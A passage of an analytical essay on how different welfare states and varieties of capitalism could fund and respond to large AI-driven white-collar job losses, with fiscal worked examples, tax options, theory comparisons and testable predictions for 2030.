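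Standardization may be a weaker guide to which jobs are at risk from generative AI than it was for robots, because generative AI isn't limited to routine work. The advice to copy similar countries has some support, since cash transfers like Bolsa Família spread widely within Latin America. But it is less useful when every country of a type has the same gap, as would be the case if none of Brazil's neighbors has managed to give informal workers unemployment insurance.

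Adding types improves the theory's account of how firms decide. Neither original type would lead us to expect that managers in Munich might determine the future of clerical work in Kraków. But China still doesn't fit any of the four added types, and in both China and France the state plays a larger role than a theory centered on firms allows.

More types don't solve the other problem, which is that workers within one country can have very different protection.

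| Country | Better protected | Less protected | What the second group often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Permanent employees | Temporary workers, people under 25 | Higher benefits after dismissal, a minimum income |
| Italy | Permanent employees | Temporary workers | Long-lasting benefits |
| Japan | Regular staff of large firms | Part-time and agency workers | Job security, company training |
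| South Korea | Union members at large firms | Non-regular and subcontracted workers | Unemployment insurance, bargaining power |
| China | Employees with formal contracts | Flexible workers | Unemployment insurance, dismissal rules |
| Brazil | Registered employees | Informal workers | Severance pay, unemployment insurance |

Germany has a milder version of the same divide, between workers with and without a works council. Hall and Soskice's reasoning about firms still works for better-protected workers. Mizuho, for example, did what their theory predicts for a company that can't easily dismiss people. The reasoning works much less well for less-protected workers, who are a large group in all of these countries and a majority in some. For them, the theory needs to give the type of contract as much weight as the type of country.

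## Can each kind of welfare state pay for large job losses?

When AI eliminates a job, the government loses the tax on the worker's wages and usually starts paying a benefit. Each lost job therefore costs the government more in a welfare state with high taxes and generous benefits. Whether such a state can afford large job losses depends mainly on how much AI adds to national income and whether the government can tax those who receive the gains.

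### Payroll contributions and general taxes

Welfare states raise money mainly through social contributions and general taxes. Employers and workers pay social contributions on wages, usually into a fund for pensions, health care or unemployment. General taxes, such as income tax and value-added tax (VAT), go into the ordinary budget. Eustat's *Social Protection income indicators by country (horizontal %). 2023* (2025), a table of European data, shows that contributions provided 64.5% of Germany's funding for social protection and the government 33.7%. In Denmark, the government provided 75.5%.

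The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) allows a comparison with the United States.

| | Germany | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contributions, share of tax revenue (2023) | 38.4% | 0.2% | 23.5% |
| Personal income tax, share of tax revenue | 26.4% | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| Corporate income tax, share of tax revenue | 6.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| VAT, share of tax revenue | 18.5% | 20.8% | None |
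| All taxes, share of GDP (2024) | 38.0% | 45.2% | 25.6% |

Denmark's contributions almost disappear in this table because the OECD counts only compulsory payments to the government, which excludes fees for voluntary unemployment funds.

General taxation does not protect Denmark's revenue much from falling wages, because most personal income tax comes from wages too. Together, social security contributions and personal income tax provide 65% of tax revenue in Germany, 57% in Denmark and 64% in the United States.

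How a country funds benefits matters more for how its government can respond to a shortfall. If Germany raised contribution rates, clerks would become more expensive to employ and AI would become more attractive to employers. Germany could use general taxes instead, but people may then feel less strongly that they have earned their benefits. Denmark can replace one tax with another without changing anyone's right to benefits.

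### A worked example

Suppose AI reduces a country's total wages from 100 to 90 and raises profits by 10. A generous state taxes wages at 40% and replaces 60% of lost pay, while a lean state taxes wages at 25% and replaces 30%. Both tax profits at 25%.

| | Generous state | Lean state |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax on wages | 4 | 2.5 |
| New spending on benefits | 6 | 3 |
| New tax on profits | −2.5 | −2.5 |
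| **Gap in the budget** | **7.5** | **3** |
| Gap if companies book the profits abroad | 10 | 5.5 |

The lean state has a smaller gap because its workers bear more of the loss. If benefits are tax-free, displaced workers in the generous state lose 6 in take-home pay and receive 6 in benefits. In the lean state they lose 7.5 and receive 3, so they are 4.5 worse off. Their loss and the government's gap of 3 add up to 7.5, the same total as in the generous state.

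A higher profit tax could not easily close the gap, because it would have to take all of the 10 in new profits in the generous state and 55% of them in the lean one. At the existing 25% rate, profits would have to rise by 40 in the generous state and by 22 in the lean one.

The example leaves out growth, lower prices and new jobs, all of which could help. If half the displaced workers found equally well-paid jobs and profits still rose by 10, the gaps would shrink to 2.5 and 0.25. Lower prices would let each benefit payment buy more. The example also leaves out consumption taxes and time limits on benefits.

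### Growth may not be enough

Growth from AI can strain a government's budget even if everyone keeps a job, when most of the new income goes to lightly taxed capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled this in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* using 2023 data for the European Union, where governments tax labor income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%.

In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12%, but wages rise by only 2.8%, while capital income rises by 23%. Tax revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy:

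*Revenue lost, as a share of the economy = (tax rate on labor − tax rate on capital) × fall in labor's share of income*

The two tax rates differ by 17.4 points and labor's share falls by about 4.5 points, so the loss is about 0.8% of the economy.

The change in the deficit then depends on how much governments expand public services such as schools and hospitals. If these services grow by 11% to keep up with demand, the deficit rises by 0.87% of the economy. If they don't grow at all, it falls by 1.54% of the economy. They could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit.

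The increase in the deficit ranges from 0.41% in Luxembourg to 1.43% in Slovakia. It closely follows the gap between labor and capital taxes and is only weakly related to the size of public services. This is evidence against the view that the biggest welfare states face the biggest problem, but it applies only to growth without job losses. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out unemployment benefits, the largest cost in the worked example.

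### Four scenarios for the US budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, examines what AI could do to the US federal budget if Congress changed nothing. The official projection is that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after 30 years. The table shows how much lower the debt would be in each scenario.

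| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
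| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt still rises from its current level in all four scenarios. In the first, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, such as pensions, which rise only with prices once people have retired. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has tended to keep much of its spending stable as a share of GDP.

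The second scenario reduces debt more than the first because richer people pay higher tax rates. The fourth adds twice as much growth as the second but reduces debt no further, because the researchers assume an average tax rate of about 15% on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% on the richest fifth's income overall. If labor had shared in the gains, debt would have been 94 points lower.

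None of these estimates includes new help for displaced workers or the full cost of existing aid for people who lose their jobs. Third Way, a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the Budget Lab at Yale that AI could reduce the deficit by 1.6% of GDP in favorable conditions, but by only 0.8% after accounting for labor market disruption. The US budget therefore looks fairly safe partly because the country promises displaced workers little help.

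For temporary job losses, Dynan and colleagues discuss longer or larger unemployment benefits, wage insurance and training linked to employers' needs. If work became permanently scarce, the government could also subsidize private jobs, create public ones in areas such as elder care, or encourage earlier retirement and shorter working weeks. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest.

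They also suggest starting some programs on a small scale now, or passing laws that take effect automatically. For example, help for displaced workers could begin once unemployment had stayed above a set level. Governments would then not have to build a program during a crisis, although a badly chosen trigger could start it too late or when nobody needed it.

### Ways to tax the gains

**Capital.** The simplest option is to raise existing taxes on company profits, dividends and gains from selling shares. This would suit the United States, where many AI companies and their owners are based. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). However, higher rates can discourage investment, and companies can respond by moving capital abroad. The risk of capital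 leaving is greater for a small country like Denmark.

**Consumption.** A VAT collects money when people spend their income, whether it came from wages or profits. The United States is the only OECD country without one, so it has the most room to raise revenue this way, although its states have sales taxes. Germany could use more VAT revenue to replace social contributions, which would make workers cheaper to employ. Denmark already gets a fifth of its revenue from VAT at a standard rate of 25%, so it has less room for an increase. Poorer households spend more of their income, so a VAT takes a larger share of it unless the government compensates them.

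**AI use.** Governments could tax computing power, robots or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. No country's tax system depends on such taxes yet, so each country would have to create its own. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt that governments could easily define or administer a tax on automation. An insurer would also pay the same token tax whether its AI replaced clerks or helped them, and the tax could slow the growth that might pay for benefits. Robot taxes are popular with Americans but not with Danes.

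The effect of these taxes also depends on how the government spends the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a capital tax that reduces inequality in the short run if the proceeds fund a basic income. The reduction is smaller if the proceeds subsidize wages, and inequality rises if they subsidize AI.

A government could tax only excess profits, meaning profits above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. In principle, this would discourage investment less than a general profit tax. Any of the three countries could build it into its corporate tax, but officials would have to decide what counts as a normal profit. Companies could also move their patents and software to a country with lower taxes.

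**Public shares.** A government could own part of the AI industry through a public fund and use the dividends to pay for benefits. Like Senator Sanders, the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose getting the shares through a one-time tax on AI companies. This approach mainly suits the United States. Dynan and colleagues point out that when companies avoid taxes to pay their shareholders more, a government that owns shares benefits too. But the fund could lose money, and politicians might use it to influence companies.

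### Countries without large AI firms

Most countries will buy much of their AI from abroad. In the earlier example, an insurer replaced 20 clerks who cost €1 million a year with an AI system costing €300,000. If the insurer is German and the supplier American, €300,000 leaves Germany. The other €700,000 stays as profit that Germany can tax, or goes to customers as lower premiums. If the supplier had little competition and charged €900,000, only €100,000 would stay. The case in the worked example where profits are booked abroad is therefore extreme, but it becomes more realistic if a few foreign companies can charge high prices.

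Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect for Europe. If foreigners owned all the capital that automation added and European governments taxed only their own residents' capital income, the deficit would rise by 2.9% of the economy, even if public services did not grow. If governments instead taxed capital income where companies used the capital, the deficit would rise by 0.8% with services that followed demand, or 0.2% with services that did not grow.

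That kind of tax is easier to collect from a data center in Frankfurt than from an American company that sells AI over the internet. France, Italy, Spain and Britain have introduced taxes on some revenue of large digital companies, but the United States has threatened tariffs in response. VAT is easier to apply to foreign AI. A German insurer generally pays 19% VAT on AI services from abroad and can't reclaim it, because insurance is exempt. Most other companies can reclaim VAT, so the tax falls on their customers instead.

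A country without AI firms can also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's oil fund does. But it has to pay the market price, which already reflects the profits investors expect, so it would do unusually well only if AI companies earned more than expected. A country that taxes its own AI companies can share in their gains without buying shares. European countries cannot rely on the EU to make up the difference, because its fund for displaced workers is tiny.

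### More exposed or better able to pay?

The worked example supports the view that generous welfare states are the most exposed, but it exaggerates the difference between what they and less generous states can afford. If wages make up half of GDP, gaps of 7.5 and 3 equal 3.75% and 1.5% of GDP. At Danish and US tax levels, respectively, those gaps would be about 8% and 6% of revenue.

Defenders of generous systems reply that these countries have more capacity to tax and can use the revenue to share AI's productivity gains. Denmark collects far more tax than the United States as a share of GDP, and its voters have accepted high taxes for decades. But it already uses much of that capacity. The United States has more room to raise taxes and is home to many of the companies it would want to tax, yet Congress passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025.

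Generous states could also balance their budgets without sharing the gains. Bastani and colleagues calculate that if cash benefits rose only with prices or wages, spending on them would fall by 1.5% to 2% of the economy, more than enough to cover the 0.87% increase in the deficit. Pensioners and unemployed people would then fall behind as the owners of capital grew richer. Sharing the gains would require larger benefit increases and therefore more revenue.

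The timing of spending and revenue could matter as much as the type of welfare state. Benefit spending rises as soon as people lose their jobs, while growth and new taxes may take years to bring in money. Governments can borrow in the meantime, and Denmark, with public debt of around 30% of GDP, can do so much more easily than the United States. If the jobs never returned and the profits went abroad, borrowing would only delay higher taxes or lower benefits.

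## Will national responses converge or diverge?

Whether national responses converge depends partly on what one compares, because two governments can adopt the same policy and still pay very different benefits. Political economists were debating convergence long before generative AI, and their theories imply different national responses to it.

### Instruments, spending and outcomes

Convergence means differences between countries shrink over time. Suppose unemployment benefits replace 30% of previous pay in one country, 60% in another and 90% in a third. If all three governments raise their rates by 10 points, the rates become 40%, 70% and 100%. The countries have moved in the same direction, but the gap between the highest and lowest is still 60 points, so they have not converged. They would have converged if the rates had become 50%, 60% and 70%. They would also have converged at 20%,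 25% and 30%, which would be worse for workers in every country.

The finding also depends on the measure. After the equal increases, the highest rate is 2.5 times the lowest, down from three times, so a researcher who used ratios would report some convergence. Percentage points seem better here because they show what share of pay a clerk has lost.

Researchers can compare countries' policy instruments, spending or outcomes for workers, and countries may converge on one of these but not the others. If the United States and Sweden both had a retraining grant, their instruments would be more alike, but their spending would still differ if the American grant paid $100 a week and the Swedish one paid 80% of previous wages. Different instruments can also lead to similar outcomes. A German clerk and a Danish clerk might both still be able to pay the rent a year after AI takes over their work, the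 German because dismissal is expensive and the Dane because unemployment benefit is generous.

### The logic of industrialism

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr and three colleagues argued that industrial technology would make societies more alike, whatever their politics. They reasoned that modern industry needed educated and mobile workers, professional managers, and detailed rules about pay and discipline, so industrializing countries would have to build similar schools, firms, and labor laws.

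The argument for convergence may fit AI better than it fit factories. A few companies supply the leading models, and an insurer in Ohio can use the same model as an insurer in Munich. If claims departments work best when one clerk supervises an AI system that handles hundreds of files, both insurers will probably organize the work that way, and a rival that doesn't will have higher costs.

But countries with similar offices can still provide different benefits. Hall and Soskice note that world trade had grown for fifty years without making national institutions alike. In a 1983 book, Kerr accepted that industrial countries had become more similar in how people worked and lived than in their political systems. AI could also weaken the pressure that Kerr and colleagues described. Governments built schools and passed labor laws partly because industry needed trained and cooperative workers,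 and employers who need fewer workers have less reason to ask for them.

### Building on national strengths

By the 1990s, many people expected globalization to make countries more alike, as Kerr had expected industry to do. Firms would move wherever labor was cheap, and governments would compete to keep them by cutting taxes and regulations. Hall and Soskice replied that firms also depend on the institutions around them. A German manufacturer that relies on skilled workers and long-term suppliers may gain little by moving to a country that has neither. Companies can put each activity where the institutions suit it. General Motors, for example, had an engine plant in Düsseldorf, and Nissan put design facilities in California. Such moves reinforce national differences, because companies want each country to keep the institutions that attracted them.

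A shared shock should therefore lead to what Hall and Soskice call a "bifurcated response." In liberal economies, firms press for deregulation and mostly get it. In coordinated economies, many firms join unions in defending the rules, since both have invested in skills and relationships that depend on those rules. As evidence, they report that average union membership fell from 40% of employees in 1974–84 to 34% in 1985–92 in four liberal economies, but stayed at 57% in ten coordinated ones.

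By this reasoning, AI would lead American insurers to cut staff quickly and ask for fewer rules, while German insurers would retrain their clerks and ask the state for larger training subsidies. Much of what the two countries have done so far fits this prediction.

However, the steady average in the coordinated economies already hid declines in Austria, Japan and the Netherlands. AI could also break up the alliance between firms and workers. German employers defend costly rules because they need their employees' skills. An insurer that used AI to handle claims would no longer need its clerks' skills, so it would have less reason to defend those rules.

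If the alliance did break up, it would be hard to rebuild. Hall and Soskice acknowledge that a coordinated economy can deregulate, but a liberal one would struggle to become coordinated even with the right laws, because firms and unions need experience of trusting each other. Over a long enough period, this difference favors convergence on the liberal type.

### Old institutions with new functions

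Baccaro and Howell (2011), in *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory*, argue that scholars have paid too much attention to whether institutions survive and too little to what they do. They tracked union membership, strikes, the level and coordination of wage bargaining, and unions' role in policymaking in 15 rich countries from 1974 to 2005. Union membership fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year, or about 12 points over the period. Only Belgium and Norway had no clear decline. Even in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, membership started to fall in the 1990s.

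Countries converged on low levels of strikes, but not in how they bargained over wages or involved unions in policy. These lasting differences seem to support Hall and Soskice, though Baccaro and Howell think they are partly superficial, because the same institution can come to serve a different purpose. For example, centralized bargaining once reduced inequality, but governments and employers later used it to keep wage growth below productivity growth.

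France is an example of how this can happen. Between 1998 and 2002, it introduced a 35-hour week and gave employers more freedom over working time if they negotiated the change. Many firms had no union to negotiate with, so the law let a single employee sign if a national union had authorized it. Firms reached 70% of such agreements this way in 2001. A 2004 law made it much easier for firm-level agreements to depart from industry-wide ones. French workplaces ended up with more worker representatives than before, and managers gained more freedom.

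Baccaro and Howell say the common result is greater employer discretion, with fewer limits on how managers run the workplace. They endorse the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck's call to study what capitalist countries have in common. In his 2009 book on Germany, Streeck treats change as normal under capitalism, because employers keep trying to escape the limits society puts on them. On this view, a German works council could keep all its current legal rights but use them mainly to settle how quickly clerks' jobs disappear.

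The argument is hard to test without measuring discretion directly, because its supporters can say that the purpose of any surviving institution has changed. Baccaro and Howell also use "convergence" to mean a shared trajectory, "even if the current resting place along that trajectory is not" the same. A shared trajectory alone does not meet the definition of convergence given above.

Jefferys (2019), in *The neoliberal convergence of European industrial relations*, accepts that employer discretion has increased everywhere, though more in some countries than others, but asks whether economic forces or political choices caused the increase. If political choices caused it, governments can reverse it. Britain's new dismissal rules and some of the Chinese rulings on replacement by AI both reduce employers' discretion.

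### Thelen's three paths

In *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity*, Thelen (2014) argues that both sides confuse coordination among employers with equality among workers, and measures the two separately. The coordination score combines the power of national employer associations, cooperation between unions and management, and wage coordination. The solidarity score combines the share of workers covered by collective agreements, involuntary part-time work and youth unemployment.

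Between the 1980s and the 2000s, Germany and Japan remained about as coordinated as before but became much less equal. Denmark and Sweden became less coordinated but kept their high levels of solidarity. On a single scale from liberal to coordinated, Germany would look stable and Denmark would seem to be becoming more like the United States. One of the most important criticisms of the two-type theory is that this scale leaves out changes in equality and solidarity, which matter most to workers.

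Thelen concludes that countries are liberalizing along three distinct paths.

| Path | Main examples | What happens to protection | What AI could mean for clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | United States, Britain | Collective protection weakens and individuals bear more of the risk | Quick dismissal and modest benefits |
| Dualization | Germany, Japan | A shrinking core keeps its protection while other workers go without | Permanent clerks stay, temporary clerks and applicants lose out |
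| Embedded flexibilization | Denmark, Sweden | Rules become looser, but the state supports training and income for everyone | Dismissal followed by benefits and retraining |

Dualization can happen without anyone attacking the existing system. In a *Juncture* interview published by the British think tank IPPR, Thelen describes how German unions, employers and political parties worked together to make apprenticeships more advanced. This raised the cost of training, so many small firms stopped offering places. The remaining firms could pick the best applicants, and young people from poorer and immigrant families lost out. AI could have the same effect if apprentices have to learn to supervise complex systems and small firms, such as small insurers, cannot afford to train them.

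The Nordic path is also easier to leave than its past success suggests. Thelen cites the Netherlands, which took about 20 years to bring large numbers of women into part-time jobs with good protection. A center-right government then cut some of the policies behind this. "You cannot stop pedalling," Thelen warns. Denmark has since cut graduates' benefits, and Finland has cut its support for adult study. If such cuts continue, Nordic workers will still be easy to dismiss but will have less support afterwards. This would bring their countries closer to the American path, as Baccaro and Howell would expect.

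### Exports, consumption and the two types

Baccaro and Pontusson's *Rethinking Comparative Political Economy* (2016) puts less weight on how firms cooperate and more on who buys what a country produces. Its table of annual growth from 1994 to 2007 shows differences between two countries that Hall and Soskice put in the same group.

| Country | Growth in exports | Growth in household consumption | Main source of growth |
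|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.7% | 0.9% | Exports |
| Sweden | 7.3% | 2.7% | Both |
| Britain | 5.2% | 3.6% | Household consumption |
| Italy | 4.2% | 1.6% | Neither |

When German prices rose by 1% relative to prices abroad, German export growth was about half a percentage point lower. Swedish exports showed no such link, perhaps because Sweden sold more services and communications technology. Germany therefore had a reason that Sweden lacked to hold down wages. Each estimate uses only 13 annual observations, so neither is very reliable.

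Baccaro and Pontusson also show that the two types no longer predict trends in inequality. Between 1975 and 1995, the ratio of pay near the top of the wage distribution to pay near the bottom rose fastest in the liberal economies. Between 1995 and 2011, it rose more than twice as fast in Denmark and Germany as in Britain, and it fell in Ireland. Baccaro and Pontusson suggest that scholars may need to abandon the two categories. Others have criticized the theory for treating workers as passive. The sociologist Bob Jessop argues that there is one capitalist system with internal variations, not several separate types.

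On this theory, Britain could do more than Germany to support displaced workers. If British clerks lost their jobs, they would spend less, and household spending drives the British economy, so a British government would have a strong reason to support incomes. A German government would worry more that higher payroll contributions would make exports expensive. There is no sign of this yet in Britain's low unemployment benefits, but the country has not faced large job losses from AI.

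Hope and Soskice reply in *Growth models, varieties of capitalism and macroeconomics* that growth models support recent versions of the two-type theory. That is plausible, since Germany could hold down wages for so long partly because its unions and employers coordinated them. *Rethinking Growth Model Analysis* (2026) disputes Baccaro and Pontusson's account of how and why governments choose policies that favor a particular kind of growth. Baccaro and Pontusson's theory does leave the choice of policy open, because a British government that wanted people to keep spending could also make borrowing easier.

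### Pressures in both directions

Bakir (2026), in *Varieties of Labour Market Institutions*, compared 25 countries before and after the 2008 financial crisis. All of them faced pressure to make their labor markets more flexible, but their institutions remained distinct. The study is descriptive, so it can't show what kept them different. AI will probably add both to the pressure on countries to converge and to the pressure to stay different.

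| Pressure | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Convergence | Insurers copy a rival whose AI has lowered its costs |
| Common suppliers | Convergence | Firms everywhere reorganize around the same few models |
| Policy borrowing | Convergence | American reformers propose Nordic-style unemployment funds |
| Similar fears | Convergence | Threatened workers in most countries want income support |
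| Existing programs | Divergence | Germany has a training allowance to expand and the United States does not |
| Organized interests | Divergence | Hyundai's union can strike over robots, but few American clerks have a union |
| Tax systems | Divergence | Denmark can fund benefits without raising the cost of labor |
| Industry mix | Divergence | A country full of back offices loses more jobs than one that exports machinery |

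Competition and common suppliers mostly affect how firms work, while borrowing policies from other countries affects which instruments governments choose. Existing programs, organized interests and taxes have more influence over how much governments spend and who benefits. Countries' policy instruments may therefore become more alike while their spending continues to differ widely.

There are also limits to how well countries can borrow each other's institutions. Hall and Soskice cite research by Pepper Culpepper on attempts to introduce West German apprenticeships in East Germany and France. Governments could pass the laws but could not create employer associations that firms trusted with private information. An American state would have the same difficulty copying Swedish job security councils, but it could copy a wage insurance payment fairly easily.

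The European Union requires some convergence among its members. Hall and Soskice doubted that international negotiations would make national institutions alike, because governments defend the rules their own firms depend on. The AI Act shows that European governments can agree on common rules for a technology, but those rules do not determine what support dismissed workers receive.

### Slow change in tasks

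The outcome will also depend on how many jobs AI eliminates and how quickly. If AI changed most office work but eliminated no more jobs each year than retirements and resignations free up, governments would have little need for new programs. Firms would adapt through existing institutions, so national differences would persist.

Hall and Soskice's account fits this case best. In *The politics of growth models* (2023), Baccaro and Pontusson also expect continuity in normal times, when the groups behind a country's growth model are largely shielded from electoral competition and the main parties agree on the model's key policies.

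Outcomes could still converge somewhat. If firms everywhere adjust by hiring less, young applicants could do equally badly under very different laws. Baccaro and Howell would also look for changes that attract little attention, such as managers using software to monitor clerks more closely while the collective agreement stays the same.

### A decade of heavy white-collar losses

Suppose an insurer with 1,000 clerks will need only about half of them in ten years. If 6% of its clerks leave each year and it hires nobody, 539 will remain after a decade. A German insurer could reach that number without dismissing anyone, while American and Danish insurers might dismiss 461 people in the first year.

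All three insurers end up with the same number of clerks, but different people bear the loss. In Germany, it falls on the people who would have filled the 461 vacancies. In the United States and Denmark, it falls on the dismissed clerks, though the Danish clerks get much more support. A study that counted only jobs would report convergence and miss these differences.

In this case, job losses are large enough to put pressure on institutions but slow enough for governments and organized groups to adapt those institutions. Thelen's framework is most useful here because its three paths describe who keeps protection as well as how many people keep jobs.

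These paths might not last the decade, though. Baccaro and Pontusson expect the coalition behind a growth model to shrink in a crisis, which helps challengers who reject the status quo. In the IPPR interview, Thelen says that white-collar workers have rarely been attached to the traditional institutions of coordinated economies, and that clerks and professionals can both find their skills out of date. If both felt threatened by AI, they might join low-paid workers in demanding training and income support for everyone, and Germany could then move toward the Nordic path. But heavy job losses also strain the budgets of generous welfare states, so Nordic countries could cut benefits and move toward Germany or the United States.

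### Rapid replacement of most paid work

In the most extreme case, AI takes over most paid work within a few years. The institutions that distinguish the two types would then lose much of their purpose, because works councils need employees to represent, strikes work only if employers need the strikers, and payroll contributions depend on wages. The few people still employed would work for employers with more discretion than ever.

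Kerr's argument would gain the most support, at least for policy instruments. Almost every government would need ways to provide income without employment and to tax the owners of AI. Baccaro and Pontusson's emphasis on demand would also become more relevant, since companies would still need customers and most households would have no wages to spend.

The same policy could still produce very unequal outcomes in different countries. Suppose two countries tax AI profits at 30% and share the revenue equally among their residents. If taxable profits are $40,000 per person in one country and $10,000 in the other, residents receive $12,000 in the first and $3,000 in the second. Differences between welfare regimes would then matter less than differences in who owns AI and which governments can tax it.

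Governments might not even converge on the same policy tools. Some could create public jobs instead of paying cash, and others could leave more of the burden to families.

### AI progress and the speed of reform

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

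The table shows how many doublings would fit into the time that some reforms have taken or will take, if the trend continued.

| Change | Time needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Britain's furlough scheme after its announcement | 1 month | 0.3 |
| Bringing Britain's new unfair dismissal rules into force | About 1 year | 3 |
| Training a German apprentice | Usually about 3 years | 10 |
| Bringing Sweden's retraining queue under control | About 3 years | 10 |
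| Extending Japan's employment insurance to more part-time workers | About 4½ years | 15 |

Ten doublings would turn 27 hours into almost 14 years of full-time work. Someone who starts an apprenticeship today could therefore finish it in a very different labor market, and the officials who wrote the training rules could not have known what that market would need.

The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if the human testers on the harder tasks were stronger,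 which the analysis could not test.

AI progress may also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Governments therefore can't rule out the rapid case.

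But a time horizon measures what AI can do, not how many people it replaces. Models also did worse in METR's tests when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Much of a claims clerk's work, such as deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe, is easy to check, but deciding whether a customer is telling the truth is not. Firms also take time to reorganize, and in early 2026 AI was still saving American workers little time on average.

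Governments can raise a payment within weeks if they already have a system for making it, while new training programs and bargaining arrangements take years. A sudden shock would therefore push most countries toward cash payments, at least at first. Their policies would become more alike, but the amounts would probably still depend on what each country paid before. Hall and Soskice accept that negotiated change is often slower than change through markets, though they think the results can be just as good. Germany could benefit from its negotiated approach only if AI disrupted jobs slowly enough for negotiations to finish.

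### Predictions for 2030

The theories contain little about AI, but each implies a different pattern in how generous benefits are. The table uses invented replacement rates for a clerk who has been out of work for a year. The average gap between the two liberal economies and the two coordinated ones starts at 30 points.

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Sweden | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
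| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | |
| Kerr | 45% | 50% | 60% | 65% | All differences shrink |
| Hall and Soskice | 25% | 35% | 65% | 75% | The gap between the types grows |
| Baccaro and Howell | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | All rates fall by the same amount |
| Thelen | 25% | 35% | 60% for the core, 40% for others | 70% | Germany divides its own workers |
| Baccaro and Pontusson | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% | Britain catches up with Germany |

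Official statistics often take a year or more to appear, so a check in 2030 would mostly have to compare 2025 with 2029. The predictions below are more specific and include thresholds that researchers could adjust before they see the data.

- **Kerr:** The spread of replacement rates among rich countries falls by at least a quarter, and at least two liberal and two coordinated economies introduce the same permanent new program, such as an income payment that requires no work record.
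- **Hall and Soskice:** The average gap between liberal and coordinated economies grows by at least five points. German employers' associations defend the training allowance and works councils' rights, even in industries where AI has replaced many clerks.
- **Baccaro and Howell:** Dismissing a worker becomes cheaper or quicker in most countries of both types, even where the law stays the same. If Britain still protects employees after six months and dismissals there cost more than in 2025, that would count against them.
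- **Thelen:** In occupations exposed to AI, the employment gap between established staff and people under 30 grows in Germany and Japan but not in Denmark or Sweden. Nordic spending on training and benefits per unemployed person does not fall.
- **Baccaro and Pontusson:** After similar losses of office jobs, Britain increases income support more than Germany does, and Germany restrains wages more than Sweden. A country's reliance on household spending predicts its response better than its type does.

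More than one of these predictions could come true. Germany could protect only a shrinking core of workers, as Thelen expects, while employers gain discretion over everyone else, as Baccaro and Howell expect. The clearest conflict is over the gap between Britain and Germany, which Hall and Soskice imply will grow and Baccaro and Pontusson's theory implies will shrink.

The comparison would be informative only if AI had displaced enough people to make governments respond. A reasonable threshold would be a fall of at least 10% in clerical employment between 2025 and 2029 in several countries of each type. If losses were smaller, unchanged benefits would fit almost any of the theories. If AI had instead taken over most paid work, replacement rates would be a poor measure, because many young people would have no previous pay to replace. Researchers would then learn more by comparing the incomes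 of people who had never had a job.
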